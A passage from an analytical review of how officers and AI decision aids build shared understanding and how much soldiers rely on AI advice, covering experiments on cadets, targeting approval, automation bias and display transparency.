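The partners also developed little shared vocabulary. People shortened their descriptions to "spiral" or "checkerboard", while the model kept repeating full ones such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern". When the model was the worker, it sometimes mentioned its software's ID numbers for the tiles, and some people began to use them too. People adapted to the model more than it adapted to them. Poelitz and colleagues cite two more favorable studies from 2026, in which people and AI did converge on the same words for things, but they doubt that this proves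 real common ground.

The errors that remained are the most relevant to a headquarters. When two people can no longer see each other's work, they usually compensate by asking more questions and checking more often, but these pairs made fewer clarifications and corrections when the helper couldn't see the board. In one session, a person asked whether a tile was in the right place, and the model replied that it could not see the board and went on to the next instruction. In another, a person told the model to rotate a tile by 90 degrees, then had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle because the model had placed it the old way again.

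The study is small, with ten people in each combination of role and view, and it had no all-human pairs for comparison. Poelitz and colleagues also warn that the results apply to only one model, and they expect later models to behave differently. Developers can probably reduce the problem, since Wu and colleagues found in a 2025 study that collaboration improved when they adapted models to do more of this checking.

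People would have to change as well. In a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie, people were less willing to correct a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI system. An officer who thinks correcting software is pointless could leave a small error in the plan.

The puzzle results favour research that starts from a machine's outward behaviour. A picture of the board improved accuracy more than four rounds of conversation did. This suggests that a planning staff would learn much more from having the system draw its interpretation of an order on the map than from a written reply saying it has understood. On the map, an officer could see at once if the system had moved the wrong reserve.

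### How shared understanding drifts

Common ground also has to last. In November 2026, Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research published an account of how it decays when people and AI agents work together for months. They followed four members of a scientific team and seven members of a machine-learning team, and kept records of their own work with agents. In all three groups, people built a shared understanding and acted on it, but their understandings diverged as the work changed, and they had to rebuild common ground.

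The scientists kept their notes, data definitions and plans in a store that both people and agents could read. They also had an agent ask the team structured questions, one at a time, before it began an analysis. Once, three members gave three different answers to the same question, which exposed an existing disagreement while it was still easy to fix. But the team did not always record the discussions that resolved such differences in the files, so the agents could end up with the conclusion but not the reasons for it.

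The machine-learning team met regularly to agree on priorities. Between meetings, its members often believed they were pursuing the same goal when each understood it slightly differently. Agents made this harder to notice because they produced more code and analysis than any one person could follow. The Microsoft group had a similar problem with its files. Its agents consulted the written goals first, but the team often changed its intentions in conversation without updating them. By the time of writing, the group had accumulated 186 meeting transcripts, and it was difficult to know which parts of the record an agent was using.

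A headquarters could easily drift in the same way. Suppose a commander's written intent on Monday is to destroy a bridge, but at Wednesday's meeting the commander decides to keep it for a later advance. The officers in the room now share a new purpose, while a planning agent still uses Monday's file. Its plans will look sensible and contain the commander's own words. The officers' mental model of the agent may be accurate except for which version of the intent it is using.

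Giving agents more to read is unlikely to be enough. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that files of background information raised the cost of running agents without generally making them more successful. It may help more to mark each goal as current or superseded, record who changed it and why, and have the agent show which version it used. Military staffs already number and date their orders, so they have an advantage over the Microsoft group, as long as changes made in conversation reach the written order.

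The Microsoft account offers cases that suggest what to look for, and its researchers call it "illustrative and generative rather than confirmatory". They studied few people, none of them in a military headquarters, and in one case they studied themselves. They also used AI to help analyse the interviews. Still, the drift they describe would not show up in most laboratory experiments, which end within a few hours, before anyone's goals have had time to change.

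### Cohesion

The proposal's remaining claim is that shared models should strengthen the bonds within a team. In human teams, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found a correlation of 0.40 between team cognition and cohesion, but they had only seven samples with 425 teams, and the true figure could lie anywhere from 0.07 to 0.73 depending on the setting. They expected each to influence the other. Members of a close team would pay more attention to what the others tell them, which would improve their shared knowledge, and a team that understands its work would feel more capable and hold together better.

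Some of cohesion's apparent value may come from shared knowledge. When DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus predicted performance from cohesion and teamwork alone, cohesion had a weight of 0.22, which fell to 0.14 once they added team cognition. A commander who built morale without improving what people knew about each other's work might therefore gain less performance than you would expect from the simple correlation.

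The evidence on mixed teams is indirect. The study by Hanna and Richards and the NeoCITIES experiment both measured trust, which is related to cohesion but not the same thing, and neither shows that a shared model created a bond.

Cohesion is harder to measure in a mixed team than among people, because some of the usual questions have no clear meaning for software. A researcher could measure the officers' bonds with each other and with the system, but combining these into one score would hide the most important changes. A three-person team has three human pairs, but replacing one person with an AI system leaves only one, and replacing two leaves none. Officers could also become fond of an excellent system while their bonds with each other weakened, and the average might not change.

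Stronger attachment to a machine could also increase overreliance. In the earlier example, an officer and an aid disagreed in 22 cases, and the aid was right in 16 of them. Suppose the officer grows attached to the aid and sides with it ten percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. The officer then accepts 1.6 more pieces of right advice and 0.6 more pieces of wrong advice, so the pair's score rises by one case. But if rejecting right advice does one unit of harm and following wrong advice does nine, the change adds 5.4 units of harm and prevents only 1.6, so total harm rises by 3.8 units even though the pair is right more often.

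Attachment might instead make people better at correcting the machine. Corti and Gillespie found that people were more willing to repair misunderstandings with a system that had a human-like design. A crew that regards a system as one of its own may make the effort to correct it when it misreads a map. Both effects could occur together. Officers might stop checking the system and so notice fewer misunderstandings, but correct more of those they do notice. Bonds among the people on the team probably carry less risk. A junior analyst who feels secure in the team may find it easier to tell a colonel that the software is wrong.

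### An experiment that changes only the shared model

A proper test of the teaming view would vary what people know about the machine and what information it has about them, while keeping the system's accuracy, the display and the workload the same. Air-defence crews would suit such an experiment because they make decisions quickly and researchers know the right answer in every simulated case.

Half the crews would learn what the system checks, what it leaves to them and where it tends to fail. The others would spend the same time on equally technical lessons that don't help them predict the system, such as how engineers build a radar. Researchers would separately vary the machine's half of the shared model. For half of each group, the system would receive a live record of what the officer had seen and was responsible for, and would use it to time its prompts. For the rest, it would use a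 different crew's record, so that prompts came just as often but at the wrong moments. A further group would get no prompts, to show whether any difference arises because well-timed prompts help or because badly timed ones do harm.

Before the main trials, each crew would predict what the system would do in a set of deliberately misleading cases. If the crews with the useful lessons predicted no better than the others, the lessons would not have changed their mental models, and the trials could not test the theory. Given Mathieu's results, the trials could also measure teamwork, including how often crew members volunteer information, to see whether teamwork explains any gain.

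The system would then make planned errors. It would mislabel some aircraft, give no alert for others, and sometimes leave the most dangerous one off its list. Researchers would record how often each crew accepted right advice and how often it accepted wrong advice. If the lessons improved the crews' judgement, they would accept right advice more often and wrong advice less often. If they accepted both more often, they would only have learned to trust the system more.

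The three views predict different results. Advocates of teaming should expect the best performance when both halves of the shared model are in place. On the tool view, most of the improvement should come from the lessons, and the system's model of the officer should add little. Sceptics would expect neither to help much with aircraft that the system left off the list, unless the crew had another way to see them.

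If the lessons had an effect about as strong as the 0.25 correlation for similar models in action teams, the experiment would need roughly 120 crews for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, compared with Mathieu's 56 pairs. It would need more crews to show that the two halves achieve more together than separately. Updating the system halfway through would add a test of predictability. Crews with the most accurate models might adapt faster, or they might miss more of the new errors because they had learned where they didn't need to look.

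## Do soldiers trust AI advice too much or too little?

Experiments have found both too much trust and too little. Israeli military personnel approved fewer strikes when a machine supplied the intelligence than when a human analyst did, while civilians in a simulated drone war usually deferred to a robot whose advice was random. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians of the same age, and Australian officer cadets seemed to ignore AI labels. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers used different tasks and comparisons.

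### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

In the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the simple task of deciding whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. The countries included the United States, Japan, Sweden, China and Russia, though the Chinese and Russian samples covered only people in cities.

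Everyone began with five clear practice pictures with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they had answered correctly. In the ten test rounds they had 10 or 7 seconds, and some of the aircraft's features were partly or fully hidden. After they answered, a teammate usually gave an opinion, and they could keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its opinion was right.

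People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a middling background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Background was measured by a short quiz, how much people had heard about AI, and whether they had written code or used AI products. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, complete novices distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people who know more see its limits.

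The rate of switching can't establish this by itself, because a switch may correct a mistake or create one. Another of Horowitz and Kahn's results gives the account some support. Among people who had done badly in practice, they looked at the switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. The share that were corrections rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as people's background in AI increased, so knowledge of AI seems to have helped these people tell good advice from bad. However, the sample included few real experts, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

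Many participants also had little reason to trust their own judgement. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, when guessing would get 2.5. It is sensible for someone who is nearly guessing to accept a well-tested adviser's opinion, even if it turns out to be wrong. People who got every practice picture right changed their answers after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

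The description of the adviser's training had a small effect, raising the rate of switching by less than two percentage points on average. The effect was larger for people who already viewed AI favourably. When the adviser was described as well tested, people switched most often for a human analyst, but when it was described as still in training, they switched more often for the AI. Harder pictures raised switching by about four percentage points for both kinds of adviser.

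### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
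|---|---|---|
| **Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials analysed** | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| **Rejected right advice, as a share of all trials analysed** | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| **Predicted chance of following advice when it was wrong** | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two rows are shares of all trials, including those where the advice was right. About half the advice was wrong, so the chance of following a given piece of wrong advice was roughly twice the figure in the first row. The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

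The reason is less clear. The cadets knew much more about AI, and 14 per cent of them answered both quiz questions correctly. But in the statistical model, being a cadet predicted who would follow wrong advice, while background in AI and practice scores did not. Military training could explain the difference, but so could how the academy selects its students or which cadets volunteer for a survey. The course director invited 529 cadets, and 45 per cent took part in return for a tiny amount of course credit.

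The timing of the tests is another possible explanation. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after generative AI had come into common use. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But someone who has since found made-up facts in a chatbot's answers may be warier of any AI advice. Repeating the civilian survey would test this explanation.

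The cadets and civilians reported almost the same general trust in AI, averaging 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a questionnaire on trust would have largely missed the difference between the groups. The cadets were more excited about AI and saw more uses for it, but they also worried more about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while clearly more civilians agreed than disagreed.

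Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's training. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training. Whether the adviser was human made almost no difference. The young civilians responded to neither the adviser's training nor whether it was human. The researchers had made both kinds of adviser equally likely to be wrong, so the descriptions didn't show whose advice was better. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, and it would be in a headquarters with honest test reports. But the same habit could mislead officers if a supplier or a superior exaggerated a system's test results.

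Horowitz, who worked on both studies, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". He sees it as evidence that training against automation bias could work. The experiment also tested only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the results don't show whether cadets would notice a threat when the system gave no warning.

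### A doubtful figure for rejected advice

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice. If so, underuse would be the bigger problem, and West Point's training would have done nothing to reduce it. But the figure for cadets, who reportedly rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent of all cases, is surprisingly high. Since about half the advice was right, they would have rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of right advice.

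The number of rounds suggests a simpler explanation, that the analysis also included rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. The paper describes selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted that answer, which should have left only about half of the easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis instead covers close to the full number. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and AI advice came in four of the nine experimental conditions, so there should have been about 524 such rounds, and the analysis covers 516. For civilians, the expected number is 1,560 and the analysis covers 1,592.

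Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the person changed their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", got the same answer from the AI and stayed with it would therefore have counted as rejecting correct advice.

The effect could be large. Cadets were right 77 per cent of the time during practice. If their first answers in the easier test rounds were about as good, then in roughly 199 of the 258 cases of correct advice, the AI's advice matched the answer they had already given. That leaves at most 59 cases in which they could have rejected correct advice, or 11 per cent of all trials instead of 44 per cent. Civilians were right only 52 per cent of the time during practice, and the same calculation gives them a maximum of 24 per cent.

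These figures are rough because the test pictures were harder than the practice ones, but they cast doubt on the findings that underuse was far more common than overreliance and that it was equally common in both groups. Kahn and colleagues also warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The result for wrong advice is more secure, because abandoning a right answer for a wrong one is an error however it is counted.

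### Approving a strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, tested AI advice on targeting, a more serious decision than the factual question of identifying an aircraft. According to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a close replica of an AI system that armed forces use in targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's outline of the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, suggests that people might defer to a machine because it seems objective, or avoid it because they worry about its limits and about who will be held responsible for a mistake.

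In a study Shereshevsky describes, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias. The gap between the two sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

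Careful reasoning could produce the larger gap at high collateral damage, even though it looks like an emotional reaction. Suppose an officer believes human analysts are right about such targets 90 per cent of the time and the machine 85 per cent. If a wrong strike is four times as bad as a missed target, the officer should require more than 80 per cent confidence, and would approve both recommendations. If the likely civilian deaths make a wrong strike eight times as bad, the threshold rises to 89 per cent, and the officer would approve only the human analyst's recommendation. The small difference in perceived accuracy would then affect the decision only when the stakes are high.

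Whether this officer is making a mistake depends on how accurate the machine is compared with the analysts, which approval rates don't measure. The Israeli result is therefore clearer evidence of a preference for human sources than of underuse. That preference would make the force miss some valid targets if the machine were as accurate as the analysts, but it would save lives if the machine were less accurate.

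The effect of the extra information has a similar explanation. An officer who sees only a recommendation has to judge it by its source. Seeing the evidence lets the officer judge the target itself, so a general opinion about machines matters less. According to the abstract, explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation of the machine's recommendations. But a smaller gap does not necessarily mean better decisions. If explanations made people approve more of the machine's recommendations, good and bad alike, the gap would close and overreliance would increase.

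People may also object to taking moral advice from a machine even if they accept its facts. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, compares advice from a robot with advice from a person. Participants advised by the robot often questioned whether it understood morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and another found it "useful for intel" but not for advice. None described following the robot blindly, although people's written reasons are a weak guide to what influenced them. Approving a strike requires a factual judgment about whether the system has identified the target correctly and a moral judgment about whether the harm to civilians is acceptable. The moral judgment matters more as the expected harm grows, so this objection could also explain why the Israeli gap widened.

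### What senior officers say they trust

Unlike cadets and analysts, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges may soon decide which systems a force adopts, since future generals and admirals come from their ranks. Paul Lushenko surveyed a group of these officers in October 2023 and reported the results in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). He used a conjoint experiment, which randomly combines features across scenarios to estimate each feature's effect. Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology, and rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale.

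Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.59 for systems with moderate precision, 0.62 for substantial precision and 0.70 for maximum precision. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence (0.68) or protecting forces (0.66) than for strikes. They also trusted it more when people kept some control over it and when international rules governed its use.

Their trust rose with the system's quality, which Lee and See would call resolution, but the survey can't show whether it rose by the right amount. "Moderate precision" has no fixed error rate, so there is no correct level of trust to compare with 0.59. Officers also learned from the scenarios how many civilians had died and how far the technology had helped the mission, which a commander doesn't yet know when deciding whether to act on a recommendation. Lushenko's results help predict which systems senior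 officers will support, but they are evidence of trust rather than reliance.

### Advice that people could or couldn't check

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested reliance with a task closer to combat. They recruited 81 officer cadets from the Australian Defence Force Academy, most of them third-years. Each cadet played the gunner of a remotely operated weapon protecting a patrol and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. In each clip a stranger appeared, carrying something such as a rifle or a camera, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. The rules allowed cadets to shoot only after "positive identification" of hostile intent.

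Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated object-recognition software, with correct labels in some clips and wrong ones in others. Neither the correct nor the wrong labels had a detectable effect on whether cadets made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets gave the labels little weight because they were confident in what they could see for themselves. The researchers point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both tend to assume that soldiers will take notice of it.

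The labels may not have deserved much attention. The briefing warned that civilians in the area carried weapons, so even a correct label of "rifle" did not establish hostile intent. The cadets had to judge intent from the person's behavior, without help from the software. A label that read "hostile" might have influenced them more.

The study could also have missed a modest effect. The cadets made 972 decisions. If these were split equally between correct labels, wrong labels and no labels, and cadets chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time, the researchers had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about nine percentage points or more. If wrong labels had caused one extra bad decision in every 20, the researchers would probably have missed it, although an effect of that size would be serious in war.

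Participants in another experiment had much less information. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed people eight images in quick succession, each for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for an enemy or a civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot disagreed with them in a randomly chosen half of the 12 rounds.

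In the first experiment, 135 people took part alongside either a life-size robot or a projection of one. When the robot disagreed, they changed their identification 58 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72 per cent of rounds, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 54 per cent of the time. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, participants changed their identification after 67 per cent of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent.

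Even so, people could partly tell good advice from bad. Judging by the percentages in the first experiment, they gave way to the robot about 72 per cent of the time when it was right and 53 per cent when it was wrong. Out of 100 disagreements, they would have corrected about 20 of their 28 wrong answers but abandoned about 38 of their 72 right ones. They lost accuracy because their first answers were usually right and the robot was right only by chance.

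Whether the participants behaved unreasonably is less clear. They were unsure of their memories, rating their confidence at about 55 out of 100, and those who were more confident tended to keep their own answers. The robot said it could make mistakes, but nobody told them it was guessing, and they never learned which answers were right. They could judge its accuracy only by how often it disagreed with them. A person who is right 72 per cent of the time should expect a robot with 90 per cent accuracy to disagree in about four rounds out of 12. This one disagreed in six, and few people would notice the difference.

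The experiment therefore shows mainly that people readily defer to a machine they assume is competent, and less that they ignore evidence that it has failed. An armed force can create the same assumption by issuing software to its staff, even if nobody has tested it well.

People were less willing to change their answers when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies, so deferring to the robot was more likely to make them hold fire than shoot. The robot's appearance made little difference in the second experiment. People changed their answers 68 per cent of the time for a talking humanoid and 65 per cent of the time for a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box. This small gap gives only slight support to Shneiderman's worry that human-like machines mislead their users.

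Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real targeting, and they want other researchers to repeat it with soldiers. Experience may well reduce deference, but it doesn't ensure that people use good advice. A National Intelligence University study (2023) found that experienced professionals did cognitive tasks more accurately with an AI agent whose recommendations were easier to explain. But people who considered themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms.

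### Why the results differ

Each team of researchers compared its participants' behaviour with something different.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What people could check | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kahn and colleagues** | Cadets with young civilians | The aircraft, against a guide | Cadets followed wrong advice less often |
| ***Black Box Warfare*** | Machine sources with human ones | More of the evidence, when they received extra detail | Fewer approvals for the machine, until people had more detail |
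| **Dobos and colleagues** | Right, wrong and missing labels | The person on the video | No detectable effect |
| **Holbrook and colleagues** | Answers before and after advice | Only their own memory | Most people gave way |

Whether soldiers appear to trust AI too much or too little can depend on the standard of comparison. In a hypothetical case, officers approve 70 of 100 strikes when a human analyst recommends them and 60 when a machine recommends the same ones. Only 50 of the 100 targets are valid. The officers are averse to the machine compared with the analyst, but they also rely on it too much, because at least 10 of the 60 strikes they approve on its recommendation are wrong. The Israeli finding of aversion and the critics' fear of hasty approval could therefore both be true of the same headquarters.

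The Australian cadets and Holbrook's civilians probably differed largely because the cadets could check the advice more easily. They could watch the stranger for themselves, while the civilians had only a fading memory of a symbol. Staff officers can check some advice more easily than other advice. An officer with live video of a building can look for the launcher that the software reports, but one who receives a score based on thousands of intercepted calls has no comparable way to check it. Overreliance is therefore more likely for the outputs that are hardest to verify, such as forecasts of enemy intent.

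All the participants knew that nobody would die. West Point cadets earned credit for finishing the survey, not for accuracy, and half finished within 12 minutes. Real responsibility might make officers check the AI's advice more carefully, but fear of being blamed for overruling it could make them more likely to accept it.

The aircraft test and the robot experiment also used advice that was wrong about half the time. This gives researchers plenty of errors to study, but no armed force would knowingly buy a system that unreliable. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. This supports Pfaff's warning about dependable systems. The cadets' rate of 8.3 per cent may therefore underestimate the rate among officers who have used a dependable system every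 day for a year.

### A study that could decide the question

A better test would have serving targeting officers work on realistic cases for several weeks, using a system whose error rate the researchers had fixed in advance. The officers would learn that rate and see the system's record build up, as they would in a real headquarters. A second group would receive the same recommendations under the name of a human analyst with the same record. If officers accepted fewer recommendations from the machine than from the analyst, a difference in accuracy could not explain it.

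The researchers would need to know which targets were valid and record each officer's judgement before the advice arrived. They could then count only cases where that judgement differed from the advice, which would avoid the confusion over rejected advice in the West Point results.

The study should create time pressure through the workload, so officers might have 24 minutes for each target on some days and five on others. If they accepted more wrong advice on the busy days but no more right advice, haste would be making their reliance worse. To cover errors of omission, the system should also miss a real threat in some cases, giving no alert but leaving officers free to raise the alarm themselves.

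A study of how often officers follow a good system's wrong advice would have to be large, because such a system seldom makes mistakes. To reliably distinguish a group that follows 8 per cent of wrong advice from one that follows 18 per cent, researchers would need about 175 pieces of wrong advice in each group. That means 350 cases per group if the system is wrong half the time, but 3,500 (70 for each of 50 officers) if it is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. The true number would be somewhat higher, because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar.

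Before the trials began, commanders would also have to state how much worse a wrong strike is than a missed target. The researchers could then calculate, for each kind of case, whether the officers would have done less harm by accepting the system's advice more or less often. The answer might well differ between cases, since the same officers could trust the system too much on vehicles it has identified correctly for weeks and too little on buildings where a mistake would kill a family.

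## Which conditions change reliance, and which remedies work

The longer officers watch a system identify vehicles correctly, the less reason they have to check its next answer. If a check takes two minutes and the system is wrong 10 times in 100, officers spend 20 minutes on checks for every error they could catch. If it is wrong once in 100, they spend 200 minutes. A busy staff may well stop checking, and that may even be sensible. Armed forces can respond by changing the conditions in which people use the system or by adding a remedy such as a better display. Researchers have tested both, though more often on students than on soldiers.

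### A steady record

Research for the US Navy provided early evidence that aids with constant accuracy lead to more errors than aids with varying accuracy. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had 24 adults steer with a joystick and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulation, while software monitored four gauges and corrected the faults it detected. The participants had to catch the faults it missed.

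Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The software caught 14 in every block for some participants and 9 in every block for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block, so its average accuracy equaled the average of the two steady versions.

After four blocks, people using software whose reliability alternated were catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed, while people using software of constant reliability caught far fewer. Whether the constant software caught 14 faults or 9 made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the people who had used the constant software caught more faults than before, but never as many as the others.

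Parasuraman and his colleagues explain this with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and they keep that view as long as the device behaves the same way. Software whose behaviour keeps changing gives them a reason to keep watching it.

Experienced users don't always respond to a change in automation's reliability. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 US Army aviators who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. They used automation about as much when it was 70 per cent reliable as when it was 90 per cent reliable. But each trial lasted only about five minutes, so the aviators had little time to notice the difference.

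A failure after a long good record is also hard to plan for. The National Academies committee notes that when highly reliable automation fails, people's trust tends to split into two clusters, and their general readiness to trust machines doesn't explain the split well. After the same mistake, some members of a targeting cell might keep relying on the system as before while others stop using it.

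### Workload and outputs that are hard to check

Software with constant reliability seems to make people worse at detecting its failures mainly when they have other tasks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, repeated the comparison with 40 people. Constant reliability again made them worse at detecting failures after about 20 minutes. But when watching the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very well, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. People with several tasks probably move their attention away from software that has behaved the same way for 20 minutes because it doesn't seem to need watching.

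Workload also affected how much the Army aviators relied on automation. They handled four tasks at once and could hand any of them to the software. When their performance on a task dropped, they saw a prompt to hand it over. On average they rated their workload at 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they ignored one. Their answers to trust questionnaires did not predict how much they used the automation.

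Aviators scored about one point higher for every additional ten percentage points of the time that they left the automation on, so following a prompt was not necessarily a mistake. The results show that busy people rely on software more, but not that they rely on it too much.

High workload could also stop people learning how good an aid is. In the experiment reported in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, people classified ships and had no other tasks. The paper's discussion suggests that busier operators may stop tracking an aid's performance and fall back on their earlier judgement of it. A busy staff could then go an entire operation without noticing that a software update had changed how well the aid performed.

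Having only one task doesn't fully protect against automation bias, because checking the software's output can itself be demanding. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies and found the bias in single tasks too, typically diagnoses that took a lot of work to verify. The military equivalent might be a software-generated supply plan showing that a brigade has enough fuel to reach the river. To check it, an officer would have to work out each convoy's distance, load and losses, which is most of the work the software was supposed to save.

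Other experiments support this only in part. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people categorising shapes asked for automated help more often when the task was difficult, and the help influenced them more. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a test of software that warns about unsafe prescriptions, found that neither complex tasks nor interruptions changed the number of automation-bias errors. Even in simple cases, people missed dangerous prescriptions that the software failed to flag and acted on false warnings. Correct warnings still greatly reduced prescribing errors, so removing the software would have been a poor remedy.

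### Telling people how often the aid fails

The simplest remedy is to tell users how reliable the aid is. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this in 2009 with an aid for distinguishing friendly soldiers from enemies, and found that people relied on it more appropriately when they knew its reliability. Later experiments with similar information have had inconsistent results.

One reason may be that people can't tell from a single accuracy figure which answers to doubt. Separate figures for each condition, such as 95 per cent correct in clear weather and 40 per cent in fog, would be more useful, provided the testers had enough foggy images to measure accuracy in fog.

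A warning can also change where people look. In *Check the box!*, 93 people chose between job applicants with the help of an AI system. Some heard beforehand that the system made errors, some heard that they were responsible for the decision, and a control group heard neither. In the first task, those warned about errors clicked on the detailed information an average of 22 times, compared with 12 in the control group. They spent 74 seconds on it, compared with the control group's 48, but only about half as long as the control group on the less detailed pages. People varied a lot within each group.

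Telling people they were responsible had much less effect, with an average of 14.5 clicks on the detailed information. That is discouraging for armed forces that rely on a named, accountable officer to make sure someone checks the machine. However, a participant in a hiring experiment has far less to lose than an officer who approves a strike, and clicks measure how much people checked, not how many errors they caught.

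### Showing the plan, the reasons and the uncertainty

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory divide the information a display can give about the case at hand into three levels. The first covers the system's goals and proposed action, the second its reasoning, and the third its predictions and their uncertainty. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested these levels with people who managed several unmanned vehicles. Participants were better at accepting the agent's good plans and rejecting its bad ones when the display showed more information.

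It is harder to say whether such displays work equally well with good and poor aids. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) asked 193 people, mostly students, to choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions. An aid recommended one. Its information was accurate on 65 per cent of missions for half the participants and on 90 per cent for the rest.

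The plainer of two displays compared the vehicles' final scores for speed, fuel use and how easily an enemy could find them. The fuller display also showed how the aid had calculated each score, including which hazards it had included. If the aid had left out a thunderstorm on one vehicle's route, that vehicle's bar on the chart had no thunderstorm symbol.

With the fuller display, people handled right recommendations correctly 94 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent with the plainer display. They also made correct decisions in 13.5 seconds instead of 18 and reported a lower workload. The gain was greatest with the less reliable aid, where the fuller display removed the extra underuse seen with that aid. Handling a recommendation correctly is a stricter measure than accepting it, because participants also had to say whether the aid's information was accurate, so some of the improvement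 may come from people who would have accepted the right plan anyway but now understood it better.

The fuller display did not help people catch the more reliable aid's mistakes. They rejected 65 per cent of its wrong plans with the fuller display and 67 per cent with the plainer one. With the fuller display, they rejected 76 per cent of the less reliable aid's wrong plans. Gegoff's group suspects that people who trusted the aid did not study the extra information closely, although the experiment did not track where they looked.

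The more reliable aid was still safer. It gave inaccurate information on 12 missions, compared with 42 for the less reliable aid. If the same share of that information led to a wrong recommendation for both aids, people using the fuller display would have accepted fewer than half as many wrong plans from the more reliable one. A commander should therefore not prefer a less reliable aid merely because its users catch a larger share of its errors.

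Extra information can also make people less careful. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* describes an Army experiment in which people guided a convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and communicating with their command. An agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes and was right 66 per cent of the time. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* that people who knew little about their surroundings were less likely to accept bad suggestions when they could see the agent's reasons, but accepted more of them when the display added information that was hard to interpret.

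An operator can check a line such as "route B avoids recent activity" against the map. If the display adds that the report of activity is six hours old, the operator also has to judge whether the report still matters, and one with no time to do so may simply agree. How useful a display is also depends on the system's job. According to the U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, more transparency increased people's trust in a robot only when it was collecting or filtering information.

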